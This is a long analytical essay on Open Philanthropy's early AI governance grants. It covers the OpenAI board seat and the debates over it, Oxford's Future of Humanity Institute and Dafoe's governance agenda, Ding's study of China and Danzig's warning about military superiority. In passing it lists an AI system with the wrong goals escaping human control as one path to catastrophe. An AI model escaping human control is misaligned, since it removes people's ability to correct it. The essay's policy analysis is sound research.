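Governance probably received more than technical safety research, although part of the OpenAI grant counts toward each. On the low estimate, governance received $63.4 million, and $19.5 million of the OpenAI grant went to other work. Even if all of that other work counts as safety research, which is a generous assumption, technical grants elsewhere would have had to reach about $44 million to equal the governance total.

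The technical grants of 2019 make that look unlikely. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* highlights three: continued support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, continued support for Ought (another research non-profit), and a second class of AI Fellows. Open Philanthropy records $2,325,000 for that class, less than a twentieth of Georgetown's grant.

Without the Georgetown grant, it is much less clear whether governance received more than technical work. Before 2019, the top band came to only $3.6 million, and the comparison depends mostly on how one divides OpenAI's grant between the two.

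Outside estimates of AI safety spending don't settle how the money was divided. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million for spending by effective altruists in 2019. One year of the OpenAI grant exceeds the first figure, and the Georgetown grant exceeds the second, so both estimates must have left out some of this money or spread it over several years.

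Open Philanthropy spent most of its money on causes other than AI governance, which received between $63 million and $93 million over the four years. The foundation gave $100 million or more in 2016 and reported giving well over $100 million across its six main programs in 2018. Coefficient Giving puts the 2019 total at over $200 million, which, unlike the earlier figures, includes GiveWell's top charities. AI governance therefore received less than a quarter of the foundation's giving, and probably much less, since these totals leave out nearly everything it gave in 2017. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving — Description* repeats an outside count that puts funding for all kinds of AI safety at about $336 million from 2017 to 2024, or 12% of the total.

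### Staff time and the grants nobody made

The yearly totals varied widely. The four grants of 2016 came to $0.6 million, the six of 2017 to $34.2 million, the seven of 2018 to $14.3 million and the two of 2019 to $59.8 million. Some of the variation depends on which year a grant is assigned to. Open Philanthropy counted Georgetown's January 2019 award in its review of 2018, and moving it there would raise the 2018 total to $69.3 million and cut the 2019 total to $4.8 million.

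Muehlhauser attributed the swings in annual spending to how much time staff could give to the area and especially to which opportunities were available and came to their attention. Spending may therefore have been low in a given year because nobody suitable was asking for money or the right person at Open Philanthropy was busy, rather than because the foundation had lost interest.

Muehlhauser's governance list for 2020 supports this reading. It has 17 grants, almost as many as for the previous four years together. Fourteen of them are in the top band, compared with eight for 2016 to 2019. The foundation as a whole already made 311 grants in 2019 and had over 40 staff, according to the 2019 review that Gertler (2020) reposted in *Open Philanthropy*. Only two of those 311 grants are on Muehlhauser's list.

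Dollar amounts are also a poor measure of the resources each grant took, because Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff time than of money. The $30 million for OpenAI does not include the hours Karnofsky spent on its board. A small grant to an unfamiliar researcher might take an investigator as long as a much larger one to an organisation the staff already knew. Ranking the grants by staff hours might produce quite a different order, but Open Philanthropy has not published those hours.

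There is no public list of the proposals that staff turned down or the organisations they looked for and couldn't find. Ryan Carey, commenting on Gertler's post, wrote that the kinds of grant Open Philanthropy made to reduce the largest risks had hardly changed in several years. He described a typical grant as a few million dollars for an academic research group, and asked whether Open Philanthropy could also fund more direct interventions or projects in other sectors. The governance grants fit his description loosely at best, since most were far smaller and the biggest went to a company's parent non-profit and a policy think tank.

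Every recipient in the table is American or British. That might reflect a belief about where advanced AI would be built, whom the staff knew, or where they could find people able to do the work. The amounts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

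## The view that influence lay with the few leading labs

Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant because it believed that whoever built the most advanced AI would have much of the say over how safely it was built, so a funder worried about safety should get close to the builders early. It was Open Philanthropy's largest grant up to then, and Open Philanthropy (2017) explained it at length, partly because staff expected the sum to surprise people. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support and a board seat for Karnofsky.

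### Why a lab, and why OpenAI

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with industry organisations that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Staff thought such labs would be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work and for persuading other researchers to take the risks seriously. Staff also thought the labs would help shape policy discussion if transformative AI looked close.

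OpenAI and DeepMind, the London lab that Google owned, fitted best. Staff thought that Vicarious, another AI company, might also fit, but it published too little about its research for them to be confident. Their uncertainty is a little odd, because Moskovitz has since said that he sat on Vicarious's board through many rounds of funding, though he gave no dates.

Open Philanthropy expected its money to do some good at OpenAI, but wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". A donor worried about AI had good reason to want a say in what OpenAI's researchers built next, even if it had no obvious reason to fund some of their 2017 work, such as a program that played the video game Dota 2.

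The size of the grant followed from Karnofsky's forecast. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. Such a group can publish a warning or a safety technique, but the lab decides whether to use the technique and how long to test a system before releasing it. If we combine Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI in that period with an even chance, assumed here for illustration, that OpenAI would be one of the decisive labs, the board seat had a 5% chance of putting a director at a decisive lab when transformative AI arrived. A hits-based funder could reasonably pay a lot for that chance.

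The best argument for the grant was probably its flexibility. Staff found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and a research grant made in 2017 might address a problem that never arose. A director who knew the lab well could respond to whatever happened. The foundation would also learn about AI research and meet leading researchers by working with OpenAI, which would help with its other grants.

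Open Philanthropy wrote much less about how one director could change a lab's behavior. Loeber used tax filings to reconstruct the board's membership in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* and found six directors at the end of 2017. Karnofsky was the only one who was neither a founder nor an employee. The others were Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark.

### Karnofsky's role and his ties to OpenAI

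Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for high-quality basic research and for more work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He also wanted OpenAI to analyse future policy problems in depth, and hoped to connect it with outside groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had disagreed about openness. When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI broadly to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy thought this might be the right approach, but that the opposite might be, for example if a major breakthrough had to be kept secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement. They still expected the two organisations' different assumptions to lead to more disagreements, and thought these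 would make for useful discussion. Staff counted both the shared values and the different assumptions in OpenAI's favour, so it is unclear what they would have counted against it.

The page ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had based its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for the grantee.

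Commenting on Hoffman's April 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Sarah Constantin wrote that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She didn't mind funders finding candidates through friends, but thought an impersonal test should follow, and Open Philanthropy had published no comparison of AI safety organisations. She added that private influence is much harder to account for publicly than a charity's results.

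A friend of Amodei's, who commented as Aceso Under Glass, replied that grants were not prizes in a fair competition, and that the other major labs belonged to companies or governments and could not take donations. That explains why OpenAI was the only leading lab where a donation could come with a board seat, but it doesn't answer Constantin's main point. Open Philanthropy's staff had consulted other labs and safety organisations, but they published nothing that would let outsiders check whether someone without these ties would have made the same decision.

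### Hoffman's objections

Constantin was commenting on one of two posts that the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman wrote against the grant that month. Some people had called the seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. If OpenAI barely needed the money, he reasoned, it was getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that someone deciding a year later how to help with AI safety would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good choice.

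One reader pointed out that money pledged is not the same as money received, which turned out to be an important correction. OpenAI later said that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). Open Philanthropy gave about 22% of that total.

Hoffman also replied that if $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, then the grant had helped to scale up an organisation that he thought increased the danger. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, in July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, to 5,000. He estimated that this would take up to $12 million for hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. One year of Open Philanthropy's grant would have covered more than half of the combined cost.

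Moskovitz doubts that the money sped anything up. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner, or that its other donors might have given more. He remembers Altman's invitation to join in as friendly, with no pressure to accept. He hopes Open Philanthropy's involvement slowed things down.

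Moskovitz has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible. It also strengthens Hoffman's point about endorsement, because if Altman was so relaxed about the $30 million, the money was probably not the main attraction. Altman may have wanted Karnofsky's advice. But the endorsement also signalled to people who worried about AI risk that OpenAI was a respectable place to work, and Sutskever wrote in a July email that a shortage of smart people was now the bottleneck. I would guess the endorsement helped OpenAI more than the money did.

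In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that OpenAI's existence made a race more likely. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work before trying something dangerous. If it has a close rival that it trusts less than itself, it may skip some of those checks to stay ahead, and the rival may notice and do the same. DeepMind had been well ahead until OpenAI became a credible competitor. OpenAI's published results also helped others catch up, including some who might care less about safety.

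Christiano, speaking for himself, agreed that coordination usually gets harder as more groups join, but thought that a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to help. He thought the main question was whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well. He expected openness to have little effect, because access to chips and researchers would matter more than access to results published in 2017. He conceded that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment.

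Others thought Hoffman had exaggerated OpenAI's importance. Andrew Schreiber argued that AlphaGo had done far more to start a race than OpenAI had, by alerting governments and scientists in Asia. Another reader pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab were also serious competitors, and that Facebook's lab openly said it was aiming for human-level intelligence. The same objection applied to Open Philanthropy, whose list of labs had left both out.

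These readers were right that the race did not depend on OpenAI alone, but the founders' emails support Hoffman's view of what OpenAI was for. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman writing in 2015 that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Four months after the grant, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The founders were clearly racing, though they may still have been more careful than their rivals.

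Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups that worked directly on the long-run problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined. This objection has held up less well than the one about racing, because the leading labs did go on to build the most capable systems. OpenAI also did some important safety work. Christiano led its alignment research until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

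Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview published in January 2023 (Patel, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky*). He accepted that OpenAI had helped to speed up AI and that, all else being equal, this was bad because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. His defence depends mainly on that comparison, which nobody can check. He also stressed that much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not consider it one of the foundation's worse grants.

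### What became of the seat

OpenAI's plan to create a for-profit company was an early test of Karnofsky's influence. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and by that summer they and Musk had agreed to create the company. Open Philanthropy's explanation in March had described OpenAI as a non-profit and mentioned no such plan. Altman told Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, that the change had "irked" Karnofsky, who might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm offer by then. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019.

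Karnofsky was still an OpenAI director when the conflicts of interest from his board seat became acute. The researchers who left to form Anthropic, a rival lab, had first asked the board to push Altman out and failed, according to a New York Times report quoted in Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife. Karnofsky resigned from the board in autumn 2021, citing the potential conflict. By August 2025 he was working at Anthropic, according to Podcasts Distilled's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025).

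Toner joined the board that September. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat. That seems likely, but Open Philanthropy's published terms include no right to name a successor, and the three years of funding had ended. The foundation had a former employee on the board, a much weaker position than having its own seat.

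On 17 November 2023, Toner and three other directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive of OpenAI. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board at the end of the month. In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down.

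She went further in a May 2024 interview, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty, as Hetzner (2024) reported. She said he had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the problem was worse than being outvoted, because Open Philanthropy had wanted a close view of a leading lab, and the lab could apparently launch its most important product without telling its directors.

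Toner's testimony came up again at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. Musk's lawyers cited the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

OpenAI's non-profit parent still exists as the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved this structure in October 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts the foundation's stake at 26%. Bracy (2026) explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the foundation control the company's board even if it sells that stake. But Inside Philanthropy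 (2026) found that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosures, to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His role is much like the one Open Philanthropy wanted for Karnofsky, but there is no sign that the 2017 grant played any part in his appointment.

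### The grant by its own review questions

One of Open Philanthropy's three questions for following up the grant was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading AI research groups. It is, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* put its value at $852 billion. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for seeing this in 2017, when many informed people thought OpenAI was just one lab among several.

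Another question was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, or had changed the foundation's own thinking. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what he could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. That is fair, but the public knows of no decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky. In the one known case where Karnofsky objected to a major change, the move to a for-profit, OpenAI made the change anyway.

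Staff also planned to assess how well they and OpenAI's leaders agreed on the main issues. In 2017 they had described those leaders as "highly value-aligned" with them. That agreement had made the partnership attractive, but it did not last. By 2021 the adviser who had been one of their closest links to OpenAI had left to start a competitor, and in 2023 their former colleague voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

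Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant more fully after three years, before deciding whether to renew it. The foundation would consider whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. No such review appears to be public. The public evidence does not show that the involvement tangibly helped, which is a poor result for a grant whose whole case depended on influence. The foundation picked the right lab but overestimated what it could achieve with one seat on the board.

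## The view that research had to come first

A director at the right lab still has to know what to argue for, and in 2017 hardly anyone could say with confidence which laws or company practices would make advanced AI safer. Open Philanthropy therefore also paid researchers to study this question. Most of the money went to Oxford, and smaller sums went to an economist in Virginia, a law school in Los Angeles and a tiny group that studied AI forecasts.

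### When success might do harm

Muehlhauser set out the argument for this kind of grant in 2020. A funder can't buy a good outcome from transformative AI directly, so it has to choose an intermediate goal, such as a new law or a safety practice, and hope that reaching it improves the outcome. He found it difficult to name goals that clearly would. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Faster AI progress might help if economic growth made politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

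Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", because nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative. He used simple arithmetic to show how it affects a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000.

Now suppose the grant has the same 40% chance of success, a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but each dollar now buys half as much expected benefit. A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many more grants that do nothing than grants that backfire. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty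 was often enough to push a goal below the minimum benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy wanted. He had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, including technical alignment research.

Extending his example shows what research might be worth. If a study could reliably reveal in advance whether the second grant would do harm, the funder would make the grant in only 80% of cases, and would expect 40 units of benefit at an expected cost of $800,000. At $50,000 a unit, that benefit is worth $2 million, so the study would be worth up to $1.2 million. If it identified only half of the harmful cases, it would be worth up to $600,000. A study that left the funder as unsure as before would be worth nothing, and the main doubt about the grants described below is whether they paid for research of that kind.

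Muehlhauser's reasoning seems to have been only partly in place when the foundation made its grants three or four years earlier. Staff already thought in 2015 that campaigning for regulation was premature, and Open Philanthropy's first investigation of the cause listed research in law, ethics, economics and policy among the things a philanthropist could fund. Karnofsky also warned in 2016 that policy work could backfire. But these were worries about regulation in particular. The broader claim, that it was unclear whether pursuing many governance goals would do good or harm, seems to have come later. The fuller explanations of the early research grants are mostly about the quality of the researchers and their need for money.

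Open Philanthropy also funded other work without waiting for the research. It made its first large grant to Oxford in March 2017, the same month as its grant to OpenAI. In 2019 it committed more than twice as much to the Georgetown think tank as it had offered the Oxford institute and the other researchers in total since 2016. Staff may have believed that nobody yet knew which policies would help, but they did not think this was a reason to hold back from everything else.

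### The Oxford grants

The Future of Humanity Institute was the obvious place to start, because Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI. Oxford had set up the institute in 2005 under Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had helped to change Karnofsky's mind. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), the institute was to receive £1,620,452, or $1,995,425, which included an earlier grant to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity researcher.

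The institute planned to keep £1 million of the money in reserve and spend the rest on new junior staff. It spent about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and had only about £327,000 that it could use as it liked. With £1.327 million, it could offer someone a job before hearing back about a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants. The reserve was a sensible use of a private donor's money, since academic funders rarely pay for reserves, but it made the institute more stable rather than funding work on a particular question.

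Beckstead, who had worked at the institute, investigated the grant. He considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. He also liked the other researchers' breadth and their sympathy with effective altruism. The institute collaborated on technical safety with DeepMind, a leading lab.

Open Philanthropy openly acknowledged the institute's weaknesses. Much of the institute's best work was Bostrom's, and he already had funding and gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Doubling the budget might therefore produce much less than twice the useful work. Staff also thought that the institute had somewhat limited technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology, and little experience of policy analysis or advocacy. Inexperience in policy is a serious weakness in a group meant to discover which policies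 would help, because someone who has never seen a regulator at work may not know which proposals a government could carry out.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who had studied the causes of war and peace between great powers, brought some of the missing expertise. In a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, he called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy" (Dafoe 2017). Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for his work on the global politics of advanced AI. The gifts paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and salary, relocation and health insurance costs while he spent part of the next year in Oxford.

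In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended another £323,646 for the same research, this time to Oxford. It published only a few sentences about its grants for Dafoe's work, with no list of strengths and reservations, so its reasons for backing him have to be inferred from the work itself. By 2018 he was leading a group at the institute, and that group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said the group had almost a dozen people.

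In July 2018, Open Philanthropy made a much larger renewal, offering the whole institute up to £13,428,434 over three years for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what matters most for humanity's long-term future. The biggest parts were for a training programme and for hiring and keeping staff in biosecurity and in Dafoe's group. Bostrom compared humanity's technology to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to an unsteady foal, and described the gift as "a nice apple specifically for the foal". Oxford Martin School called the grant the largest donation the university's philosophy faculty had ever received.

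### Dafoe's map of the questions

Dafoe's group needed a research agenda for a subject that barely existed. Dafoe published one, *AI Governance*, in August 2018, a little over a year after his first draft. Open Philanthropy funded his research for much of that time, so its money very probably supported the agenda. Dafoe singled out Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for thanks, which means the funder also helped to shape the questions.

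Dafoe began by imagining that in a year's time a leading lab would conclude that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or engineering within 6 to 24 months. The lab would need to know how hard it would be to make such a system safe, which abilities would come first, and what plan for using the system would be best for the world. Dafoe wanted researchers to think about these questions before a lab had to answer them in a hurry.

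He named four ways that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Surveillance and automated weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers and cause a war. A system with the wrong goals could escape human control. Even if the world avoided all three, competition could force everyone to continually give up what they valued to keep up.

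Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a city. The "technical landscape" covers what AI systems might be able to do, when, and how safely, and corresponds to knowing the price and strength of steel. "AI politics" corresponds to understanding what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might obstruct one another. "Ideal governance" corresponds to drawing up a master plan that everyone could accept.

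Inspectors could enforce a treaty against dangerous AI systems only if outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which is a technical question. Governments would sign only if they feared a race more than they hoped to win it, which is a political question. They would also have to agree on the treaty's purpose. If researchers found that inspectors couldn't verify safety without seeing a country's military secrets, that would help people decide whether to campaign for the treaty at all.

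The technical cluster starts with whether progress will be gradual or sudden. Dafoe gave a formula for one way it could be sudden. If progress depends on three inputs and is limited by the lowest of them, then f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z). When X is 0 and the other two are 1, progress is 0, and raising X alone to 1 raises progress to 1. A better algorithm might have this effect if plenty of powerful computers were already available. Dafoe put the question of gradual or sudden progress first because, if most important abilities arrived together in this way, it would be pointless to study their order.

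He used a looser definition of transformative AI than the funder, counting anything that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. He thought this would connect his field with the wider debate about AI and keep researchers alert to developments that start small, since few people would have seen the first steam engines as revolutionary. He admitted that the looser definition might distract researchers from the largest effects.

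Dafoe deliberately did not say which questions mattered most. He told researchers to look for ones that were important, tractable, neglected and suited to their skills, but he thought the simplest rule might be to start with whatever interested them most. This is reasonable advice for attracting talented people to a new field, but it is less helpful to a funder who needs to know whether tighter regulation would do good or harm.

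### Ding's study of China

Jeffrey Ding's work on China shows what the group could do with a narrower question. China's State Council had published a national AI plan in July 2017, and many Western commentators were describing an arms race that China might be winning. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) examined this account using his own translations of Chinese policy documents, data on Chinese and US industry, and conversations with people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions.

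Ding identified four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and commercial activity. For each he found one or more measures of a country's share of the world total, such as its share of AI experts or of investment in AI companies. He averaged the measures within each driver and then averaged the four results.

| Driver | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8% | 46.2% |
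| Data | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial activity | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half of America's AI capability on this index, and led only in data. Some people, including Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that data would matter more than everything else. Ding calculated that data would have to be more than four times as important as each of the other drivers for China to match America. His figures imply a multiple of about 5.2, which makes his case a little stronger.

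He called the index a first attempt, and it was rough. He used the number of mobile phone users as a stand-in for data, which is a poor guide to the data's quality. The commercial figures were also changing quickly. China's AI start-ups received 11.3% of the world's funding for such companies in 2016 and 48% in 2017, so an index based on one year could look out of date the next. The broad finding that China was behind is more reliable than the ratio.

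The study also corrected some beliefs about how China made policy. Local governments and companies had started planning for AI before the national plan appeared, and they often pursued their own interests rather than carrying out orders from Beijing. Ding also found some serious Chinese discussion of safety and ethics. A book by Tencent's research institute and others, for example, called for strong regulation. Contact with Western work on safety was still limited. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions.

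Research like Ding's could reduce sign uncertainty. One argument against regulating AI in the West was that development would shift to countries with lower standards. Someone who thought China was already ahead would find that argument much more worrying than someone who thought it had half of America's capability and was beginning to debate its own rules. Ding's study provided some evidence of where China stood, but it did not settle the debate because it did not measure how China would respond to Western regulation.

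Open Philanthropy's part in Ding's study was indirect. None of the grants on Muehlhauser's list was specifically for the study, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy commissioned it. Open Philanthropy did say that its earlier support for the institute had helped to fund part of the governance program, where Ding worked, so it can claim some credit for the group that produced the study. Ding also thanked Muehlhauser for comments.

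### Hanson, AI Impacts and UCLA

The first of the other research grants gave Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, $277,435 over three years to study a single scenario. Good Ventures' *George Mason University — Research into Future AI Scenarios* dates the grant to June 2016. Hanson planned to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single company or government in control, and to work out what society would then look like. Staff hoped he would write a book.

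Open Philanthropy did not necessarily think Hanson's scenario was the most likely future. It wanted more careful analysis of AI scenarios in general, and thought that Hanson's work could be a model for others. Hanson had already outlined the project and would have worked on something else without the money. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that advanced AI might turn out to be very different from other software, and that in hindsight the scenario might look as though it had been foreseeably very unlikely. That now looks like a good objection to half of the scenario, because recent progress has come mainly from training large general models rather than from accumulating separate programs. However, several companies still compete to build those models.

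AI Impacts, a small group that collects evidence about the future of AI, received much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $32,000 at the end of 2016, which *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) describes as general support for work on strategic questions. In 2018 it added $100,000 over two years. The group had worked on a large survey of AI researchers that Dafoe co-authored, and he used the results in his agenda to argue that there was perhaps a 10% chance of radical change within a decade and 25% within two. The first grant came too late to have contributed much to that survey, but Open Philanthropy supported the group for years afterward and later paid $345,000 towards another expert survey.

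In May 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the UCLA School of Law $1,536,222, the largest grant purely for governance research and about twice the total of Dafoe's three grants. The money was for a fellowship, research and meetings led by Edward Parson and Richard Re. The two fellows would do academic research and publish papers. Lawyers could supply some of the knowledge of regulation that the Oxford institute lacked, and a three-year post gave a young scholar time to learn a subject that few law schools taught.

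### Whether the research could guide decisions

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had funded this kind of work for four years. Muehlhauser still had no concrete list of intermediate goals to pursue, because staff's expectations about how such goals would affect the eventual outcome kept changing. He had come to favour a couple of goals, namely more work on ways to be highly confident that an advanced AI system will behave as intended, and wider awareness of how difficult this is. Both are sensible, but someone could probably have proposed them in 2016.

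The wider field had not made much more progress two years later. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), MichaelA and MaxRa asked 229 people who knew the subject in late 2022 how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. They ran the survey because they thought limited "strategic clarity" was still a key bottleneck. If experts were still looking for basic agreement on what to do next after six years of research, it is hard to argue that research has to come first.

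Dafoe had anticipated some of this criticism. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for AI researchers, he warned against being too sure that something will happen, being too sure that it won't, and deciding that a subject isn't worth studying because the future is so uncertain. "Uncertainty does not imply futility", he wrote. He also listed some fairly practical projects, such as case studies of nuclear power and the space race, and early signs that the situation had changed.

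He was right that uncertainty is no reason to give up, but a critic can accept that the questions are worth studying and still doubt that academic research will answer them in time. Karnofsky had made AI a priority because it might transform the world within 20 years, and six of those years had passed by the time of the survey. If AI did transform the world that soon, a funder who waited for agreement might act too late.

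Ding's study suggests that the research was most useful when someone investigated a factual question that other people were getting wrong. The broader attempt to work out which goals would help has produced much less of use. Still, the grants cost little compared with those for OpenAI and Georgetown, and Open Philanthropy never delayed its other spending to wait for the results. It could also expect the grants to produce people who understood the subject, even if their early papers resolved very little.

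### What became of the Oxford groups

After supporting GovAI in 2020, Open Philanthropy gave it another $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. GovAI became an independent non-profit and outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute, where it began. The institute closed in April 2024, less than six years after it received the philosophy faculty's largest donation. Oxford still has researchers working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

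The funder still pays for governance research too, and now invites applications from people it may not know. In a recent call for proposals, Coefficient Giving asked for work that could help people understand or reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and excluded governance research that was unlikely to have a major bearing on those risks. It expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from its staff's.

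Dafoe is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*, and he remains on GovAI's board. He might well have ended up at DeepMind without Open Philanthropy's help, and he answers to the company rather than to a former donor. But he works on the questions that the foundation paid him to study, at one of the two labs it had thought most likely to matter.

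## The view that governments needed better advice

US officials were making decisions about AI before researchers had agreed on the right goals. The US armed forces were already developing AI, and in 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on AI. Open Philanthropy wanted the people making these decisions to understand what could go wrong. It paid for a former Secretary of the Navy to address military and intelligence officials, funded seminars for congressional staff, and then gave Georgetown University $55 million to start a think tank.

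### Danzig's warning about superiority

Richard Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence policy think tank. He accepted that the American military had good reasons to want better technology than any possible opponent. But he argued that superiority is not the same as security, because complex new technologies would also bring accidents, "emergent effects" and sabotage.

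Danzig argued that superiority, usually defended as a way to deter attack, does nothing about programming errors, because deterrence only works on people who mean harm. He also expected other countries to copy American inventions soon after they appeared, often with lower safety standards. By pushing ahead, the United States would therefore increase the number of dangerous systems, including many it did not control.

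Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a country has a 2% chance each year of suffering a major attack and a 1% chance of a disastrous accident. New weapons halve the chance of an attack, but they are so complex that they triple the chance of an accident. The combined risk rises from about 3% to about 4%, even though the country is better armed. Danzig gave no such figures and thought that nobody could estimate the risks reliably, so an official who accepts his argument still can't tell when an advantage is worth giving up.

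Danzig defined an emergent effect as one that can be observed in a whole system but not identified in any one of its parts. His example was the First World War. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which draws on an interview with Danzig, railways, telegraphs and mass mobilisation let the great powers of 1914 deploy huge armies quickly. This gave each power a reason to strike before the others were ready, although no single railway or telegraph line had made the war more likely. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plans would throw the army into chaos.

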